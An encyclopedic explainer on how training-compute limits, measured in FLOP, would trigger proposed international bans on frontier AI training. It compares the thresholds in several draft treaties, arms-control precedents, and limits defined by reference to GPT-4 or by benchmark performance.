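# Training-compute thresholds as the trigger of an international ban on frontier AI

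## What training compute is and why treaty drafters use it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would require states to forbid training new models above a set number of operations, or allow it only under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found that most rely on training compute, with limits from 10²¹ to about 10²⁵ operations. No state has adopted any of them. Some domestic laws also use compute limits, but only to trigger lighter duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model and report on it.

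### Training a model and running it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a piece of text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At the start of training, the parameters are random and the model's predictions are useless. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

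Developers call this stage pre-training, and it gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is all later training of the same parameters. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. The underlying operations are the same as in pre-training. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pre-training uses more compute than fine-tuning. In three model families they compared, fine-tuning took less than a tenth as much compute as the original training. Those models date from 2022 or earlier, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, so the proportion is a poor guide to recent systems.

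Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed while the computer predicts one token after another. A ban on training therefore lets people keep using existing models, which some drafters want. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues propose a treaty under which states would stop the training of much stronger models but people could go on using today's. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

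### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed, so FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. An NVIDIA H100, a chip that AI developers have used widely, has a speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format. The number of FLOP it contributes to a model depends on how long it runs.

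Treaty drafts can need both units, FLOP for total computation and FLOP per second for speed. Scher and colleagues limit the FLOP used in training, and they also cap the speed of any group of chips outside monitored facilities at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which makes a forbidden total impractically slow to reach. They calculate that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit arithmetic and kept busy half the time, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a thousand years.

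A simple formula gives the compute of a pre-training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Inference needs only the prediction step's two operations per parameter, so producing one token with the finished model takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and training took about 47 trillion times as much.

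For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from.

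### Where known models stand

The formula works only when a developer discloses the size of the model and of its training data. OpenAI disclosed neither for GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated the training compute from the hardware and the duration of training.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues; agrees with the formula |
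| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, which calls the estimate speculative |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, from training time, hardware and company statements |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, as an approximate figure |

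Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI a little over two years after GPT-4, took about 24 times as much compute to train. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold per year since 2020. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Models above 10²⁶ FLOP were still rare then, but Epoch AI expected around 30 of them by the start of 2027 if the trend held.

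No one has published a documented estimate of the training compute used for the leading closed models of 2026, and their developers do not release training figures. A summary from Epoch AI that includes data as recent as July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Outside guesses go above 10²⁷ FLOP, but they rest on assumptions about chip supply and model size that nobody outside the companies can check. The public record may well now understate the compute used in the largest training runs.

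### What more compute buys

A count of operations is useful in a treaty only if it is connected with what models can do, and drafters rely on regularities known as scaling laws for that connection. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and recorded their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could fit it on small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it.

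Loss is an average over all kinds of text, though, so a forecast of it doesn't show whether a new model will be able to write a working cyberattack or guide someone through a laboratory procedure. Scores on broad tests do tend to rise with compute, closely enough that Epoch AI sometimes uses them to estimate a model's compute when the developer discloses nothing useful. For models whose compute Epoch knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Even this accuracy depends on comparing models whose developers got similar results from the same compute.

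Scaling laws are also observations about past models, and no theory guarantees that they will hold for larger ones. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers raise this as an objection to compute limits. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A treaty can therefore safely rely only on the fairly weak claim that, across large differences in scale, more compute has usually meant a more capable model.

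### The argument for a limit that applies before training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They settle for compute because of when a ban has to take effect.

The ban has to take effect before a dangerous model exists, because a finished model is a file that can be copied or stolen. Once it is public, anyone with enough chips can run it. Scher and colleagues argue that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, which means far more intrusive supervision of what people do with their computers. A model able to do AI research would make matters worse, since it could help find training methods that need less hardware and so weaken the limits on training compute.

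That rules out measured capability as the trigger. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and tests can only be run once training has begun. The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a test's wording can shift the results considerably, and that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does not think its own evaluations can certify a system as safe. Inspectors could instead test a model repeatedly during training and stop the run at the first bad sign. Scher and colleagues include this power for the medium-sized runs that their draft allows, but they do not trust it for the largest runs, where missing a sign would be dangerous.

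By contrast, a developer can estimate a run's compute in advance. It has to choose the number of parameters and tokens before it can reserve chips, and the formula gives the total from those two numbers. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, supervision would begin at a lower threshold, and states would report each run above it before the run starts, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Other properties of a planned model work less well as triggers. Scholefield and colleagues, citing the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, write that architecture and training algorithms are hard to express as a number, that data quality has no standard measure, and that parameter count tracks compute but is harder to monitor.

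Compute also matters for enforcement because performing operations requires chips, which are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier paper that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, governments can deny access to it, and both can count it.

The case from physical chips is strong for the largest runs and weakens steadily as the compute limit comes down. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. At the computing speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, finishing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 21,000 H100s, which are hard to conceal. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 43. A government with a secret project might use fewer chips and accept a longer wait, because the nine-month limit is commercial.

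These steps explain why a treaty should count operations, but they don't determine what the limit should be. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They choose a low limit, arguing that one set too high could end in catastrophe.

### Numerical caps in arms control

Arms-control negotiators have used numerical limits before. Scher and colleagues see the main advantage of such limits as avoiding disputes over definitions, because two governments can argue for years about what counts as a "dangerous" weapon but have less to argue about when the limit is a number.

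One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. In Article I, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reproduces, each side agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) puts that limit at about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a hundredth of the yield of the largest American test, Castle Bravo, which reached 15,000 kilotons in 1954.

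Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recounts that the delegations were instructed to agree on a text that left the figure blank, for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to settle at their summit. The figure did not come from a technical finding about which yields were safe. Agreement on verification took much longer. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reports that neither country ratified the treaty for many years, although both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, with seismic monitoring, direct measurement of yields and on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. So a cap can shape policy before full verification exists, at least between two states that both want it.

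The parallel is imperfect because yield measures destructive power, whereas training compute is an input that only tends to go with dangerous abilities. A 150-kiloton bomb is equally powerful whenever it is built, but the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP depend partly on when it was trained.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the better precedent for a limit set below what states already have. The British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States agreed to cap the displacement (in effect, weight) of their warships, with 35,000 tons as the general maximum for a new capital ship, the class that included battleships. They exchanged inventories of these ships and their tonnage, and the United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of them. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty because many existing models were trained with more compute than their proposed prohibition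 threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. They count between 50 and 100 such models as of mid-2025. The comparison is again imperfect, because a navy could break up a battleship, whereas many of these models are already public and the drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using them. Their treaty would instead restrict how much further anyone may train them.

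## The draft treaties and the limits they set

Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but other advocates of an international ban would allow up to a thousand times as much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them specify a prohibition threshold, the amount of compute above which a treaty forbids training: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, so 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, and 10²⁷ is enough to train one with a trillion parameters on about 167 trillion tokens.

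The list is a useful start, but it omits a 2023 treaty text, and one of its four figures does not match the proposal it comes from. Most of the drafts also set a lower supervision threshold, above which training needs a licence, approval or monitoring. These supervision thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP and differ even more than the ban thresholds do.

### Bans that start at 10²⁴ FLOP

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out the earlier of the two drafts with this limit. States that joined would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. They would regulate developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, who would have to show that they had safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. States would also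 have to forbid human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of compute. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), presents the cap as one of three policies to prevent human extinction, alongside a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and compulsory safety evaluations.

The words "possession and use" make this ban much wider than a limit on new training. In 2023, OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Read literally, the draft would have barred OpenAI from keeping the model or selling access to it.

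Miotti defends compute as a proxy for what a model can do, but he gives no reason for choosing 10²⁴ over some other number. His definition of FLOP covers only 32-bit operations, whereas developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, and the draft has no rule for converting one into the other. The member states would review the ban every year at a conference in Geneva. They would also negotiate to set up an agency, which would take charge of both thresholds and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

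Two years later, Scher and colleagues proposed the same figure for a narrower ban. They would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models. Training runs of 10²² FLOP or more would need approval and monitoring. An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body would be in charge. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, and the technical body would do the daily work.

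The four drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give unusually explicit reasons for their numbers in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. They start from the fact that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a model that could do AI research by itself. They argue that someone driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance should brake, and that governments should treat AI the same way.

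The drafters also think that current models may be close to some of the abilities they worry about. AI companies have begun to say that they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. The drafters expect one or two years to pass before any treaty takes effect, and training methods will improve in that time, so 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a stronger model than it does today. They therefore set the limit far below the compute used to train the frontier models of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took about 460 times as much compute as the limit allows. Some models a little behind the frontier were much closer to the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

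The reason for the supervision threshold was more practical. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach 10²² FLOP by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far looked harmless. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens takes almost exactly 10²² FLOP.

MIRI acknowledges that governments adopting these figures would be betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods and data available when the treaty starts, and that illicit research won't make 10²² enough. The drafters considered a stricter aim, which was to keep anyone from ever training a model better than those that already exist, as someone worried mainly about lost jobs might want. They chose to aim only at preventing superintelligence, but because they don't know how far above today's models the danger begins, they recommend staying below today's models anyway.

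All of this supports a limit somewhere below the 2025 frontier, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ is a better choice than, say, 3 × 10²³. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

### Bans that start at 10²⁷ FLOP

In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes putting the ban a thousand times higher, with a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation that goes into any output of an AI model, including training. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the essay. Aguirre would also cap the speed at which anyone may run a model at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and would require companies to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to a regulator.

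He argues that a compute cap gives governments a hard backstop because inspectors can verify total computation, even though it is a poor measure of risk. He doesn't derive the figure of 10²⁷. He also accepts that a compute cap, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most mental work) strong enough to disrupt society. The cap is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He relies on legal liability and licences for everything below it.

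The licences in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* depend on whether a model is strong in autonomy, in generality and in intelligence. If a model is strong in two of these, its developer must register the training with a national authority. If it is strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts, and the developer must show before release that the risk of major harm stays within set limits. A model that also exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP is prohibited until governments agree to raise the cap.

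In Aguirre's example of how this could begin, the United States acts first. The administration would cite national security and ask every company that does business in the country, or uses chips made there, to stop any training run that might pass 10²⁷ FLOP. It would tell other governments that the pause may end if they refuse to take similar steps. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would settle the limits with the member states, which would write them into law.

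The other proposal at this level is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite the April 2025 edition, it would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The two licensing figures also appear in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief addressed to national governments. Developers would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to present plans that include a way to shut the system down. Data centres and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. People who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically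 unless the model gained significant new abilities. An AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds.

In its brief, ControlAI wants regulators to prohibit particular abilities at any scale, including surpassing humans at general tasks, escaping from a designated environment and improving other AI systems. The brief contains no ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but since it deals with national regulators rather than a treaty, it neither contradicts nor confirms that figure.

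### A pause with the number left open

The list attributes its remaining figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), but this is hard to reconcile with the text of their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would temporarily halt all training above a critical amount of compute. In discussing what that amount should be, they mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and add that crossing it triggers "higher scrutiny". That describes a supervision threshold from other people's proposals. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the list may record what he and his co-authors had in mind, but their discussion of thresholds doesn't commit them to that figure.

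Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how a ban would work in hardware. Under what they call offline licensing, each AI chip would come with a budget of operations. Once that ran out, the owner would have to ask a national regulator or treaty body for a new licence, and the regulator could refuse. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, since the licence could arrive on a disk. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could have a version ready within a year by updating the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, though a well-funded group might be able to tamper with it. A budget on each chip also can't stop someone from splitting a large run into many small ones, so they would add inspections and limits on cluster size. An international body, or a group of governments that trust each other, would choose the threshold.

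| Proposal | What it forbids | What needs a licence, approval or a report | Limits on speed | Who decides | Reason given for the ban's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | Making, having or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Systems above 10²¹ FLOP | None | Yearly conference of states, later an agency | None; compute is a proxy for capability |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025 edition) | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | Licence from 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence from 10¹⁷ | AI Safety Board, in ControlAI's national brief | None in the brief |
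| Aguirre (2025) | Models above 10²⁷ FLOP | Report from 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban on running models above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, report from 10¹⁸ | National governments, later an agency | A backstop against runaway superintelligence |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | Training above an amount still to be chosen | 10²⁵ FLOP cited as a common trigger for scrutiny | 10²⁰ FLOP/s cited in the same way | International or multilateral body | Does not apply |
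| Scher and colleagues (2025) | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval from 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | United States and China, each with a veto | Nobody knows where danger starts; methods will improve before the treaty does anything |

### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have blocked the next large increase in training compute without affecting any known product, leaving existing models to the regulators. When he published his chapter in February 2025, the largest training run with a public estimate was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit, below the frontier, so companies would have to stop making models of a kind they already sell.

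This difference reflects a disagreement about whether a regulator can tell a safe large model from a dangerous one. Aguirre and ControlAI assume that developers could make a convincing case for safety and that officials could judge it. If so, only the largest training runs need to be banned. Scher and colleagues reject this assumption because, in their view, nobody knows how to make advanced AI hold human values, including regulators and international standards bodies. On that view, a licensing office would be approving models it couldn't judge, so the only safe course is to keep anyone from training them. Assessors can't yet certify a model as safe, which supports Scher and colleagues on this point. But it supports a low limit only to the extent that models near today's size could be catastrophic, and nobody knows whether they could be.

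Miotti's 2023 draft banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while the later plan from his group sets the ban at 10²⁷. Growth in AI explains the smaller part of this rise, as the largest known training run grew about 22-fold between GPT-4 and Grok-3. The remaining factor of about 46 comes from moving the limit from well below the frontier, at about a twenty-first of GPT-4's compute, to just above it, at a little over twice Grok-3's. Miotti had expected in the 2023 draft that states would have to lower the threshold over time. A ban that makes no existing product illegal is probably easier to get through a parliament, and the licences in the later plan serve some of the old ban's purpose. Still, the later plan permits training runs with up to a thousand times the compute that the earlier draft allowed.

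A fixed cap also becomes more restrictive as training runs grow, even if nobody amends it. If outside guesses are right that the largest runs of 2026 exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap at that level would have affected nobody in early 2025 but would now forbid some existing models.

### Approval by American and Chinese inspectors

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed procedure for training runs below the ban's threshold. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP first reports it to the Coalition Technical Body. Its staff get supervised access to the code and training data, and they may refuse the run for the sole reason that they can't see enough of the data. The staff also agree in advance on small changes the developer may make during training.

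Inspectors from the United States and China must then visit the facility and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. The whitelist is meant to freeze training methods as they were when the treaty began, so that nobody uses a permitted run to test a more efficient one. A method that isn't on the list would be evidence of forbidden research.

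During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can halt that run or a whole class of similar runs. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, but the body shares information about declared runs with both governments. That could make companies nervous about trade secrets, and Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

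The procedure is burdensome for some of the smaller runs it covers. If 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, 10²² costs about $10,000. A university in Brazil that wanted to spend a little more than that on training a model would need the agreement of the United States and China, and would have to host inspectors from both. Either government could also block medium-sized training runs anywhere in the world without giving a reason, at least under the wording of Article IV. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because they think no treaty can work without both countries.

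To ease the burden, the technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe, though either member of the Executive Council can veto an exemption. It can presume approval for exempted training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and allow larger ones under its supervision. Article IV sets no upper bound on these larger runs. The drafters chose a compute threshold because they don't trust anyone to predict which models will be dangerous, but the Director-General would have to make that kind of prediction for every exemption.

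Another version of *Article IV*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes exemptions harder to get by requiring two-thirds of the Executive Council to approve each one. Under this version, the agency also keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

### The presumption about intent

Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction develop it. By itself, this ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. A company caught doing a huge training run could claim it was building a better translator, and no inspector could disprove this by looking at the model's parameters.

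Article II removes this defence. If AI development breaks the limits in Article IV and the technical body hasn't explicitly authorised it, the parties must assume that its aim is superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An accuser therefore has to prove only the amount of compute and the lack of authorisation.

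Anyone who secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would thus be assumed to be trying to build a machine that could kill everyone, even though companies had sold models trained with more compute for years. The wording also seems to cover unapproved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, since Article IV requires approval for those. Other countries could first use diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, any other means they had of disrupting the project. Article II offers no way to rebut the assumption, although the treaty has a process for settling disputes.

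The rule is harsh, but developers can calculate a run's compute in advance, so few would cross 10²⁴ FLOP without knowing it. The harshness is harder to defend near 10²² FLOP, where runs are cheap and a small laboratory could easily misread the rules.

### What a speed cap adds

A cap on total training compute does not limit how long a forbidden run would take or how intensively people may use a finished model. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which applies to a whole system of connected models, addresses the use of finished models. Without this cap, a company that stayed within 10²⁷ FLOP could run enormous numbers of copies and link them into one system far more capable than a single copy. The cap is still generous, since a system the size of Llama 3.1-405B, at about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, could produce some 120 million tokens per second before reaching it.

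Koopmanschap and Barten list this number simply as a limit on processing speed, so it is easy to mistake for a limit on training. Aguirre would control the speed of training less directly. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* would require a tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing.

A speed cap on clusters would give other states time to notice and respond if a government broke the ban. Suppose the ban applies at 10²⁷ FLOP and the government uses a data centre built within the speed cap. The shortest possible training run is the total compute divided by the cluster's speed. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed, the run would take about 116 days. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, it would take about 3.2 years. Chips are rarely busy all the time, and at half their full speed the run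 would take about 231 days or 6.3 years.

The lower thresholds give the same intervals. Aguirre's reporting thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and dividing the first by the second again gives 116 days. ControlAI's licensing thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, give 3.2 years, so a data centre just small enough to avoid the compute licence would have to run non-stop for more than three years to reach the amount of training compute that requires a training licence.

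A strict speed cap can also make the limit on total compute nearly redundant. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s can perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine months, which Epoch AI regards as the economic limit for a training run. That is about half of what Grok 4 took. If *A Narrow Path* applies its speed limit to each data centre, the limit would keep companies that train in a single place well below 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, they could reach that total well within nine months.

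Both effects depend on training happening in one place. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, with similar results. Ten data centres, each within the cap, could then share a run and finish it in roughly a tenth of the time. Chips also keep getting faster, and Aguirre concedes that a fixed speed limit will cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips.

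### No government has adopted a limit

By October 2026 no government had adopted a prohibition threshold at any of these numbers. Keep the Future Human notes that the United States has also rescinded a milder rule, a 2023 executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Governments have shown more interest in limiting risk than in limiting compute. In ControlAI's account, 28 governments agreed at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to intervene in AI development that poses severe risks. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, governments committed to identifying thresholds of unacceptable risk. ControlAI proposes using its list of prohibited abilities as those thresholds. Neither commitment requires a state to stop a training run because of how much compute it uses.

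Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were not worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and that the political will for one did not exist. They were somewhat encouraged by a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people late that year, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no compute limit. For governments that aren't ready for their full treaty, Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the ban in stages.

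## Limits set by reference to an existing model

Drafters can base the limit on an existing model instead of choosing a round number. They can forbid anything "more powerful than" a named model, as a 2023 call for a pause did with GPT-4. They can turn a named model's training compute into a fixed number, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3. They can let the limit rise with the largest training run to date. Or they can cover every model expected to match a reference model on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), as one draft of a Californian bill did. That bill would have imposed safety duties rather than a ban, and limits that follow the largest run have so far been proposed for reporting rules, but a ban could use either wording.

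### "More powerful than GPT-4"

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have now signed it. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for a government moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree quickly. Developers were to use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, but the companies kept training.

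The letter gives no way to measure a model's power. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the proposal as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". To the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful" meant, the institute replied that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It didn't suggest a figure for the threshold.

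If "more powerful" than GPT-4 refers to compute, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵. If it refers to capability, the limit is the compute a developer now needs to match GPT-4, which falls as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for the same result has fallen by two-thirds each year since March 2023. By December 2026, a developer would need about 1/62 as much (3^3.75 ≈ 62).

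| Date | Limit read as compute (FLOP) | Limit read as capability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| September 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| December 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| December 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| December 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²³ |

Over the six-month pause that the letter asked for, the two readings differ by less than a factor of two, and few companies could train at that scale, so the loose wording was probably good enough. The same wording would be a serious defect in a treaty meant to last for decades. For example, a company that trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would be well within the limit on one reading and about 30 times over it on the other.

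The capability reading is also stricter than it sounds. On these assumptions, the limit fell below 10²⁴ FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would start their ban, around the end of 2025. A model trained today with just under 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be better than GPT-4. This result depends heavily on the assumed threefold rate. At a twofold rate, the limit in December 2026 would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

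Two governments that agreed to measure capability could still disagree about whether a model is more capable than GPT-4 if it writes better code but knows less law. They would also have to specify which GPT-4 they meant, because OpenAI later released GPT-4o, which Epoch AI's database lists at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the figure for the original.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI uses a threshold that combines 10²⁵ FLOP, a number of parameters and "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4". PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that this threshold may be hard to enforce.

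### Matching a model on benchmarks

California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how a legislature might more carefully define a limit based on an existing model's capability. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the draft of 16 May 2024, which covered any model trained with enough compute that it could "reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on commonly used benchmarks compared with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

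The year fixes a level of ability, so the compute that brings a model under the bill falls as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been enough by 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee left the year out when it summarised an earlier draft. Without the year, developers would compare a new model with whatever 10²⁶ FLOP can produce at the time, which is almost the same as a plain compute limit.

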